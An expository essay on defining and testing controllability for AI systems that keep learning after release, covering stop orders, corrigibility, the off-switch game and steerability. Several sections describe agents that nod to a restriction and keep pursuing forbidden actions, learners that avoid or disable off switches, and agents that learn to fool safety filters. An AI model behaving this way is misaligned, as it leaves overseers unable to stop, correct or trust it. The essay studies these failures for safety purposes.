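# What "controllable" can mean for AI systems that keep learning or improve themselves

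## What changes in an AI system after release, and what a definition of control must specify

People call an AI system controllable when those responsible for it can direct it, limit it, stop it or correct it. Engineers, medical regulators and AI safety researchers all use the word, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The disagreement is manageable if a system does not change after testing, because whichever meaning one picks, somebody can check the system once and rely on the result. But many systems now keep notes on their users, retrain on new data or rewrite parts of their own programs, so a check made in January may no longer describe the system in use by June.

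An AI model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A hospital's risk score may have thirty weights, while the large language model behind a chatbot may have many billions. Training runs the model on examples, scores its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the scores. A model is released when a tested version goes into use.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When a government institute tests a copy of a model for dangerous abilities, the results apply to the model the public will use only because the weights have stopped changing. Developers do release new versions, but they can test each one separately.

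A system is frozen, in the strict sense, if its weights stay fixed after release and it carries nothing over from one use to the next. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is therefore not frozen, even though its weights are fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that the chatbot keeps such information in a separate database and consults it much as it would a web link.

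### Where the learning is stored

Continual learning is learning that continues after release. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort it by where the learned material ends up.

At the level Pacchiardi and colleagues label CL1, a system stores what it learns in the context window, the text a language model can take into account at once. Each turn of a conversation adds to the window, so a correction in the second message affects the answer to the tenth. The window empties when the session ends. CL2 adds an external store, such as a memory file or a library of saved skills, which the system can write to and consult in later sessions while its weights stay fixed. At CL3, the system's own parameters change in response to experience. These are usually the weights, though Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to how an agent's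 parts fit together. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, as well as producing text. One system can learn at several levels at once.

A little notation covers all of this. Let *z* stand for the system's internal state: its weights, its memories, the conversation so far and whatever else it carries along. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output at random from a distribution written *p*(· | *z*, *x*), which reads "the probability of each possible output, given this state and this input". After the exchange an update rule *U* produces the next state from the old one, the input, the output *y* and any feedback *r* from the surroundings:

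*z*′ = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

A frozen system's state stays at its release value, *z*₀, so its output distribution depends only on the input, *x*. If the system keeps learning, its state, *z*, changes, and the same input can have a different output distribution a month later. A release-day test samples from *p*(· | *z*₀, *x*), while users get outputs from *p*(· | *z*, *x*). How well the test predicts what users get depends on how far *z* has moved from *z*₀ and how much that change has affected the system's behaviour.

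The update rule can be simple. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its training signal, in which the model gains 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *a*, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25 on average. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion when it has more than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release a new version each time the weights change. At the time of writing, it took one and a half to two hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next. The engineers choose the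 reward rule, but which suggestions the model learns to show depends on how users respond.

### How updates differ

An update is any lasting change to a system's weights, memory or code after release. Engineers mostly name updates by who triggers them. In scheduled retraining, staff refit the model on newer data at set dates. In fine-tuning, someone trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. In online learning, data from use changes the weights as it arrives, and no person decides on each change. In self-modification, the system chooses a change to its own weights, code or memory.

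Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning and new version releases from their account because neither involves continuous, autonomous adaptation. That suits their purpose, but the distinction is hard to maintain for questions of control. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates Composer, its larger coding model. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, recalculates all the weights, runs the result through its test suites and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. One cycle takes about five hours. Each release is a tested version, as in scheduled retraining, but there could be up to 144 of them in a 30-day month. A committee that meets monthly could approve the procedure but could hardly approve each version.

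It also matters who receives an update. Learning in the context window affects only one conversation, but memory and weights can be updated either separately for each user or centrally for everyone. With central updates there is only one system to test, but every user is exposed to whatever the others taught it. Updating each user's system separately keeps harmful changes from spreading, but creates as many systems to test as there are users. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that testing after every step would be ideal, but they judge it infeasible once adaptation is frequent and personal.

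In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike add two properties, which they treat as matters of degree. Updates are bounded if they can move the system only a limited distance from the version its developers tested, and readable rather than opaque if a person can inspect what the system learned. An assistant with fixed weights and a page of notes on each user has bounded, readable updates, while one that trains all its weights on every working day's events has unbounded, opaque ones. A bound must also specify what it measures, because a limit on how far the weights move does not by itself limit how much behaviour changes.

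What a system stores in documents is usually easier for people to read than what it stores in its weights. Someone can delete a harmful document that the system retrieves, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But a doctor can read all thirty weights of a simple risk score, and a memory made of stored neural activations is as hard to read as a neural network's weights.

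In late 2026, the readable kinds of change are the most common in general-purpose systems, which routinely learn in context and in stored memory. Learning into weights is rarer. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, describes deployed language models as "largely static" and offers a new method for changing that. Cursor's models show that a commercial product can update weights frequently from live use. An agent that edits its own memory files is modifying itself in a modest way. Stronger self-modification is a research subject, as in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), whose experiments include one on a damaged copy of the model.

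Operators of narrower systems also have reasons to keep them learning. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data on 25 product configurations over five years. A model that predicts maintenance needs in this setting has to learn each new configuration without forgetting the older ones still in production, and the sensor data are often too large to keep for full retraining. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning. Because the savings can be this large, freezing the model after release will not be the right choice everywhere.

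### Four test systems

Four invented systems will serve as hard cases for each meaning of "controllable".

| Test system | What changes | How often | What sets off an update | Who gets the changed system | Can a person read the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk model | Thirty weights | Monthly | Hospital staff | All the hospital's patients | Yes |
| Video feed | Millions of weights | Nightly | A timer | All viewers | No |
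| Coding assistant | Billions of weights | Several times a day | An automated pipeline | All customers | No |
| Self-editing agent | Its code and stored memory | At any time | The agent | The company that runs it | Yes, given enough time |

The hospital model estimates which patients are likely to get worse within a day, and staff refit it on the past year's records. It is the easy case because the model is small, it changes slowly, and a person is in charge of every change. But a new treatment can change how symptoms relate to outcomes mid-month, and the model will not reflect that until the next refit.

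The video feed ranks clips and retrains on its own click logs. Viewers can click only on what the feed has shown them, so each ranking shapes the data used to train the next one. The coding assistant is a fictional system similar to Composer, and it is hard to control because it changes quickly and is hard to inspect.

The agent does software work for one company. Its weights stay fixed, and its changes are plain text and code. The code it can edit includes the procedure by which it decides what to remember, so the agent can change how it changes. In the notation above, *U* has become part of *z*.

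None of the four comes with a bound. Someone would have to impose one.

### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition specifies a measurement and the result that counts as passing. "The assistant remains under meaningful human control" is not operational, because two people could watch the same system for a year and disagree about whether it was true. A usable definition for a system that learns must specify five things.

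One thing a definition of control must specify is the controller, the authorised person or outside system that intervenes in the AI system. Whether a video feed is controllable, for example, depends on who the controller is. The video company's engineers may be able to retune the feed in an afternoon, while a viewer has no effective way to change what it offers.

A definition must also specify the quantity controlled. The full state *z* is unsuitable because it has far too many dimensions, most of which correspond to nothing anyone cares about. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest summarising it as a behavioural profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A single definition will usually pick one item from such a profile, such as the share of deteriorating patients the hospital model misses or how often the coding assistant proposes insecure code.

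The definition must also specify how a controller can intervene. In the notation used here, the options are roughly to filter the inputs *x*, block an output *y* before it takes effect, restore or edit the state *z*, or change the update rule *U*, which includes switching learning off. These interventions have different effects. For example, blocking one bad suggestion from the coding assistant does not change the weights that produced it, and if the update rule receives no record of the block, the next version may be no better.

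The time allowed is easy to forget with a frozen system, because the system stays the same while a team investigates a fault. If a new version of the coding assistant ships every five hours and the team needs two days to trace a fault, as many as nine more versions will have gone out by then, some of them trained on sessions with the faulty one.

Finally, the definition must set a test and a pass mark and, for a learning system, also say which states of the system the test covers. The test might apply only at release, after every update, or after a long run of deliberately awkward inputs. A full definition for the coding assistant could require that, in at least 19 of 20 unannounced drills over a year, the engineer on duty brings the rate of insecure suggestions back to within one percentage point of its release-day level, within an hour, by reloading earlier weights or altering the update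 rule. The numbers are arbitrary, but a company can fail this test, and an outsider can tell if it does.

An operational definition this precise is also narrow. An assistant could pass every drill and still be getting worse in some way the drills do not measure, such as flattering its users. The definition settles whether a system is controllable in one stated sense, but someone still has to argue that this sense matters.

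### Control, oversight and alignment

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that policy writing conflates control and oversight, which they distinguish by timing and level. Control is part of the technical and practical running of the system. It acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight works at the level of policy and governance, or after the event, and often aims to detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones. Under this scheme, an alarm that alerts a person to odd behaviour is oversight, and it prevents nothing until the person uses a control. So a dashboard on the video feed does not make the feed controllable unless it informs someone who has the means and time to intervene.

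Whether something counts as a control or an outside check depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Their example is a factory line with a human inspector, which can be described as a machine plus an overseer or as a single system with a built-in control. Similarly, the tests that Cursor runs on each new Composer version are an outside check if the system is the model alone, but a control if it is the whole pipeline. Either description works if the definition uses it consistently.

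Manheim and Homewood also argue that control requires either limits set in advance or a human judging in real time. Both are harder to achieve when a system keeps learning. Setting limits in advance requires knowing the system, a condition they trace to classical control theory, but after six months of learning the system is no longer the one that was known at release. Real-time judgement requires a reviewer who understands what is happening. They think live review means little for machine-written changes to complex software, because even active developers very often cannot tell what a change will do. This weakens any plan to control the self-editing agent by having a person read its edits.

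Alignment concerns whether a system's aims fit those of the people it serves, whereas control concerns whether those people could change its conduct if its aims did not fit. The hospital model might serve patients well for years after the last employee who knew how to refit it has left, so it would be aligned but no longer under control. Conversely, a coding assistant that its makers can retune within an hour might be tuned to win approval rather than to write sound code. Continual learning makes the distinction more important because good conduct at release may not last (later sections cover the evidence).

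*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control far more broadly, as the "setting and getting of goals", and objects that much of the literature on losing control never defines the term. Under this definition, someone is in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires an ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and enough alignment among the parts. Alignment is therefore part of control, rather than an alternative to it. A society could be in control of its food supply without directly controlling any AI system, and could lose that control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control.

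That is a reasonable account of what people ultimately want, but it is too broad for comparing learning systems. It specifies no quantity to measure on the system itself, and Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "reliably" to whoever sets the goal. An engineer might ask for 95 per cent uptime, while other goals can't be expressed in numbers. One of their conditions does apply to the narrower sense of control, which is that the goal must not be certain to happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, even though it happens dependably. Similarly, if a hospital model stays accurate through a year in which neither the patients nor the treatments changed, its accuracy does not show that anyone controls it. A fair test needs a disturbance, such as a bad batch of data, and a comparison with what would have happened if the controller had done nothing.

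## Controllable as open to being stopped and corrected

When people ask whether an AI system is controllable, they usually want to know whether somebody can step in and stop it. The main international specification on the subject, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), similarly defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in how the system functions.

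To be controllable in this sense, a system must be able to show its state to the controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, so that the controller can act on the information. A video feed with an off switch but no readings would fail this condition. The system must also accept and execute instructions that change its state, which a feed with many dashboards but no switch could not do.

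The controller intervenes at control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a physical switch or a software function. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The specification counts every other state as unsafe, including uncertain ones. A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions, perhaps because a communication link has failed or it has run out of resources.

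These terms are strict for a system that learns. If nobody has tested the coding assistant since its last update, its state is uncertain and therefore unsafe, however well it behaves. A safe state also must not lead to trouble later, so a harmless version that will learn something harmful next week does not count as safe. The specification recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it, which is hard with a new version every five hours. Clause 7.2.2 sets separate requirements for continuous learning systems, but these difficulties follow from the general definitions alone.

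Neither condition comes with a numerical measure, but each could be given a simple one. A stop rate would be the share of stop orders, given at random moments through specified control points, after which the system reaches a specified safe state within a set time. A correction rate would be the share of corrections after which an unwanted behaviour disappears and does not return. For a learning system, each rate applies only to the state *z* in which it was measured, unless there is a reason to expect it to hold in other states.

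### What the law in the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar requirement for high-risk systems and also covers the people who oversee them. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build these systems so that overseers can decide not to use an output, override it or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must understand the system's limits well enough to notice anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

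The article requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but sets no threshold for adequate oversight. Oversight must work for as long as the system is in use, so a stop button that worked only on release day would not be enough. A later section covers the separate rules for changes after release. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

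To use a stop button well, someone also has to know when to press it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. TS 8200 treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but a system could easily be controllable in this sense while the oversight fails.

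### Whether agents obey an order to stop

Pressing a mechanical switch stops a machine almost directly. A language model working as an agent often receives the order to stop as text, and its weights then determine whether it stops. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that obedience to such orders should therefore be tested separately from general good conduct. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories.

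Each task has an objective, a control condition (such as a stop signal or a limit on permissions), a behaviour that the condition forbids, and a criterion for judging the result. An agent fails if it completes or materially advances the forbidden behaviour. Li and colleagues ran the tests in sealed containers with fake passwords and keys, so that an attempt to steal credentials would be visible and harmless. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model edit files, run commands and use the web. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and more capable models have since been released.

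The agent had three versions. One had no added safeguards, one used SafeSkills (a set of publicly available safety instructions), and one used AutoSkills, which automatically picks relevant instructions for each task.

| Version of the agent | Failure rate, all tasks | Gathering information about internal systems | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
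| SafeSkills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| AutoSkills | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The unprotected agent therefore failed on about 567 of the 900 tasks, and the better of the two safeguards prevented only about 45 of those failures. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the unprotected agent had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the protected agents had 600 seconds and five. Some of the improvement may come from having less time to fail. The way the agents failed is more informative than these counts. They often acknowledged a restriction, added some cautious language and kept making progress towards the forbidden goal. A reviewer who read only the final message could easily think the restriction had worked.

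ControlBench is a harsh test, and its headline figure covers different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with jailbreak techniques, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's safety training, and then filtered them. Many tasks therefore measure whether an agent resists a disguised harmful request rather than whether it halts when its operator says "stop". A failure rate of 0.63 shows that a restriction in words is a weak control point when the rest of the task pushes the agent to break it, but it does not mean that agents ignore 63 per cent of ordinary stop orders.

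The AutoSkills version is also a learning system. After a session in which the agent behaved harmfully, another model reviewed it and wrote candidate rules for later sessions. The weights stayed fixed, but the set of rules could grow. Learning aimed directly at safety did no better here than a fixed set of instructions. ControlBench does not follow one agent through a long period of ordinary learning, so it does not show whether an agent that obeys stop orders now will still obey them a month later.

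### How interruptions affect what a system learns

Theorists have studied that question mostly in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outside work matters more. It rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The human meant to protect the robot from the rain but in effect changed its task.

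In that case the robot merely avoids the work that leads to interruptions. A more capable learner could find other ways to avoid them, such as disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. Even after many interruptions, it should end up choosing actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether a system has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a running estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, *r*, plus the estimated value of what comes next, which a factor γ below 1 discounts because it comes later:

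Q-learning target: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa target: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that actually came next

In the robot example with γ = 0.9, counting only the first box, going outside earns no immediate reward. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and halting is worth 0, and the human forces a halt half the time. Q-learning computes its target from the best available next action, even when the human forces a different one, so its target for going outside is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is more than the 0.6 for sorting boxes, so the robot goes outside. Sarsa uses the action that took place, so its target averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than 0.6, and the robot stays inside.

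Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain assumptions, and they show that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property. One assumption is that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which an operator who always interrupts in the same place can prevent. The proof therefore requires the stop button to fail some of the time, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero. Under one schedule that meets the conditions, the button works with probability 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows the learner's exploration. The proof also assumes a finite set of situations, each of which the learner can reach from any other, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes.

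The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa comes from whether the effects of the supervisor's action enter the update. For some years the usual explanation was that Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one way of behaving while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns about the behaviour it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this is wrong by describing an on-policy version of Sarsa that ignores interruptions, because its updates use the next action the system would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

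Langlois and Everitt also find that methods which search directly for whatever behaviour earns the most total reward, such as evolution strategies, have the strongest incentive to get around a supervisor. These methods can favour behaviour that avoids supervised situations, and they can favour systems that merely look acceptable to whoever inspects them. Ordinary Sarsa has only the incentive to avoid supervised situations. But a robot that ignores interventions by learning as if its chosen actions always take place will also fail to learn that one of its arms is broken.

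Based on these results, an engineer can check before release which records of interventions reach the update rule and what the rule does with them. But the results offer little direct assurance about the coding assistant, because developers do not generally train large language models with the simple, table-based Q-learning that the proof covers. The company also cannot solve the problem by deleting every session in which somebody intervened. Orseau and Armstrong point out that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce a bias too. The remaining sessions would overrepresent work that nobody felt the need to stop.

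### The off-switch game

The goal of safe interruptibility is to make a system indifferent to interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) looks for conditions that would give a system a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer to the human, who can either allow the action or press the switch.

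Suppose the robot assigns probability *p* to the action being worth +1 to the human and 1 − *p* to it being worth −1. Acting at once yields *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. A rational human who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so deferring yields *p* on average. If *p* is at least one half, the robot gains 1 − *p* by deferring. At *p* = 0.6, acting yields 0.2 and deferring yields 0.6, so the robot gains 0.4 by leaving the decision to the human, who knows the action's value when the robot is uncertain of it.

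By the same formula, learning weakens the incentive to defer. At *p* = 0.99, acting yields 0.98 and deferring 0.99, so the gain from deferring has fallen to 0.01. A robot that starts at 0.6 passes 0.99 after only seven independent observations, each twice as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. In a stop test at the start, the robot would have a substantial reason to defer, but in a test a week later it might have almost none. New kinds of action would restore some uncertainty, so the incentive need not vanish for all actions at once, but it is weakest for those the robot has the most data on.

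This is arguably how things should work, because a robot that is right 99 times in 100 has little to learn from a human, and the human loses little by letting it act. The argument is reasonable if the human is reliable and the robot's probabilities are accurate, but critics have questioned both assumptions.

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields *p* − *e*, and the gain over acting falls to 1 − *p* − *e*. At *p* = 0.6, the robot still does better by deferring to someone who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. At *p* = 0.99, an error rate above 1 per cent makes acting alone the better choice. Few overseers are that accurate, and any delay from asking also reduces the gain from deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed irrational humans, and found that the robot's incentive to defer depends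 on how its own uncertainty compares with the human's unreliability.

Humans also don't always know as much as the system does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the human and the AI system private information. Even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI system avoid shutdown. Allowing limited communication between them can even make the system defer less. An agent that has read an entire codebase and works for a manager who has read a summary fits this version of the game better than the original.

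The objection about misspecified beliefs is more serious for systems that learn. Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), shows that mistakes in how designers specify the possible goals can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown order. For example, the coding assistant might measure value by whether users accept its suggestions, and its designers might never have allowed for users accepting insecure code they have not read. More data would make the assistant more confident without correcting this error, so it would lose its reason to defer when people most needed to overrule it.

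### Corrigibility, and whether it survives an update

In the off-switch game, obedience depends on a calculation that can change as the system learns. Researchers who want a more reliable form of control call a system corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction without resisting or evading them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four conditions. The system must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so that anything it creates is corrigible too.

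That last condition matters most here, because every update creates a successor. A coding assistant with a new version every five hours has about 1,750 successors a year. If each update has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving obedience to stop orders, independently of the others, and nothing restores that obedience once it is lost, the chance that it survives is about 87 per cent after a month and about 17 per cent after a year. The figures are invented and the assumption of independence is crude, but they show why a very good result for one update is not enough.

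Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, an approach that adjusts an agent's payoffs so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors, and if leaving the button out saves even a little effort, the agent does better without one. None of the approaches they examined met all their conditions.

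In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi replaces the agent's single reward with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving their ability to switch it off, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. No amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves limits on how often such an agent will violate these priorities, even if it has learned the objectives imperfectly, and extends the result to agents that create other agents.

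The proof depends on the strict order staying in place. A system that retrains all its weights on users' reactions has no obvious part that keeps it there, unless its designers hold that part fixed. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide, for an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Checks over a limited period remain possible, and in practice engineers will have to rely on those. (A later section deals with what a system can prove about its own successors.)

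### Putting the stop mechanism outside the learner

If learning can erode obedience, the obvious response is to make the stopping mechanism independent of anything that learns. TS 8200 already describes a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. After the ControlBench experiments, Li and colleagues similarly propose a control layer that sits between the model and its tools, checks each action, keeps a record of earlier stop orders and can end a task. The experiments did not test this layer, which is only a design on paper.

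This reply is strong for plain stopping. A company that cuts power to a server does not need the model's cooperation, and the switch works on version 1,000 as it did on version 1. There is also less to verify. Carey argued for systems whose response to shutdown depends on one small verified module being correct, instead of on all of the system's beliefs and goals. In the notation of the previous section, the mechanism must lie outside the state *z*, and the update rule *U* must be unable to write to it. The self-editing agent fails that requirement if it can edit the code that handles shutdown. Its owners could move that code to an account the agent cannot reach with very little effort.

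But a system can learn to get around an external mechanism even if the mechanism stays the same. Langlois and Everitt describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learned filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter. A power switch is safer than a filter because it does not have to recognise anything. Still, somebody has to decide when to use it, and that person may rely on readings or explanations that the learning system supplies. TS 8200's first condition, that the system represent its state to the controller, is therefore harder to move outside the system than the second.

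External mechanisms are also much better at stopping a system than at correcting it. Cutting the power leaves the weights unchanged, so the fault returns when the system is restarted. Stopping is also unsafe for some systems. If a ward depends on the hospital model, switching it off without a replacement could cause staff to miss patients who are getting worse. The longer a system has been in use, the more likely people are to have arranged their work around it, so stopping it can become more disruptive even though the switch has not changed.

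### The coding assistant

Whether the coding assistant is controllable in this sense depends on which order one has in mind.

| Order | Where it takes effect | Does a pass carry over to the next version? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the assistant offline | The company's servers | Yes |
| Stop training new versions | The update pipeline | Yes |
| End a task by force | The program that runs the assistant's tools | Mostly, but the safe stopping points may change |
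| End a task by typing "stop" | The model's weights | No |
| Drop a bad habit | The rewards, training data or weights | No |

Taking a version offline and stopping the training pipeline require separate controls. If a company takes a faulty version offline but leaves the pipeline running, the next version may be trained on the faulty one's sessions. Both controls are easy to test, and occasional drills are enough because neither control depends on the model's changing weights.

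The company can reliably end a task by force as long as the assistant's tools run through a program that the model cannot alter. It is harder to ensure that the task stops in a safe state. If the assistant is halfway through moving a customer's database, an instant halt could leave the data in two incompatible formats. As the assistant learns to take on longer jobs, points where it was once safe to stop may become unsafe. The company could require the assistant to save a restorable copy before each risky step, and test whether a halt at a random moment leaves a working system.

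A typed stop order needs a new test for every version, but the test can be automated. If a version obeys 300 varied stop orders out of 300, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time on orders of that kind. The test should include orders that arrive late in long tasks. It should also score what the agent does next as well as what it replies, because agents in ControlBench often acknowledged a restriction and then carried on.

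The assistant is most likely to fail the requirement that it can be corrected. Suppose the engineers discover that it often suggests code that exposes passwords, and they add an external filter that blocks such suggestions. The filter doesn't itself change the weights, but if the update rule counts each block as a lost reward, training may teach the assistant to write safer code, or to expose passwords in a form that the filter doesn't recognise. The number of blocked suggestions would fall in either case, so the company can't use it to tell which has happened. To find out, the company would have to run a later version without the filter in a test environment and have someone who knows security read the code.

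## Controllable as steerable to a chosen behaviour

A company may be able to stop its coding assistant and remove a fault, but not to get the behaviour it wants, such as short code that keeps its error checks. Control engineers use "controllable" for the second, stronger ability. They call a system controllable if some sequence of allowed inputs can take it from any starting state to any target state.

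### Kalman's rank condition

The engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out an exact test in about 1960. It applies to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input:

*z*′ = *Az* + *Bu*

Here *u* is the input the controller chooses, the matrix *A* determines how the current state carries over, and the matrix *B* determines how the input changes the state. An input first moves the state in the direction *B*. One step later its effect is *AB*, then *A*²*B*, and so on, and the controller can combine these directions by choosing inputs at different times. Under Kalman's rank condition, a system with *n* variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, meaning its columns include *n* independent directions.

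Suppose two numbers describe the coding assistant: *z*₁ is how much shorter its code is than at release, and *z*₂ is how much more often it skips error checks. The company's only input is a reward for short code, which raises both numbers equally because leaving out checks is an easy way to shorten code. Each new version keeps 90 per cent of both changes. Then *B* = (1, 1) and *AB* = (0.9, 0.9), which point in the same direction. The rank is 1 instead of 2, so the system fails the test. Starting from the release version, no sequence of rewards will make the code shorter without also making the assistant skip checks more often.

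If each new version kept 90 per cent of the change in length but only 50 per cent of the change in checks, *AB* would be (0.9, 0.5) and the system would pass. The company could get from (0, 0) to (1, 0) with an input of 2.5 followed by one of −1.25. But the version in between would be at (2.5, 2.5), so for one release customers would have an assistant that skips far more checks. The company also couldn't keep the assistant at (1, 0), because holding *z*₁ at 1 takes an input of 0.1 and holding *z*₂ at 0 takes an input of 0. Kalman's definition covers only whether the system can reach the target, so any requirements about the route or about staying there have to be added.

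Observability is the matching property for measurement. A system is observable if its known inputs and its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state. Suppose the company sees only the total *z*₁ + *z*₂ and gives no rewards for a while. If both changes fade at the same rate, a total of 1 followed by 0.9 could mean shorter code, missing checks or a mixture. If each new version keeps 90 per cent of the shift towards shorter code but only 50 per cent of the shift towards missing checks, 1 followed by 0.9 means shorter code and 1 followed by 0.5 means missing checks. The company can then tell the two apart, but only after it has released another version.

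Control over the state is also different from control over the results. The hospital's staff can set all thirty weights of their risk model to any values, so its state is completely controllable. But they can't reduce the share of missed patients to zero if the records lack the information that would identify those patients.

### Measuring how far prompts can steer a model

The rank condition does not apply directly to a large language model, which is strongly nonlinear and too big to analyse by hand. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, uses sampling instead. It treats a dialogue as a control process in which the opening of the conversation is the starting state, each prompt is an input, and the model's reply is the next state. A measuring function turns the reply into a number or category, such as its length or a formality score from another neural network.

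The reachable set from an opening contains every measured value that some sequence of prompts can produce after a fixed number of turns. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. A single opening could leave this set empty, so Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version that requires a value to be reachable from, say, 90 per cent of openings.

To estimate a reachable set, they divide the measured range into *N* bins, run dialogues with randomly chosen prompts and record which bins the replies land in. They disregard any bin that a random dialogue hits with probability below *p*. A single dialogue misses a given remaining bin with probability at most 1 − *p*, so *m* independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. There are at most *N* such bins, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. Requiring this to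 be no more than δ, the accepted risk of error, gives the bound

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

The brackets include *N* because filling *N* bins takes at least *N* dialogues. For a formality score from 0 to 1, split into bins 0.1 wide, *N* is 10. If *p* and δ are both 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 dialogues are enough.

The bound assumes nothing about how the model works. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true reachable set and repeated their procedure 200 times. With 104 dialogues, the procedure met the guaranteed 95 per cent confidence, though about 40 would have been enough.

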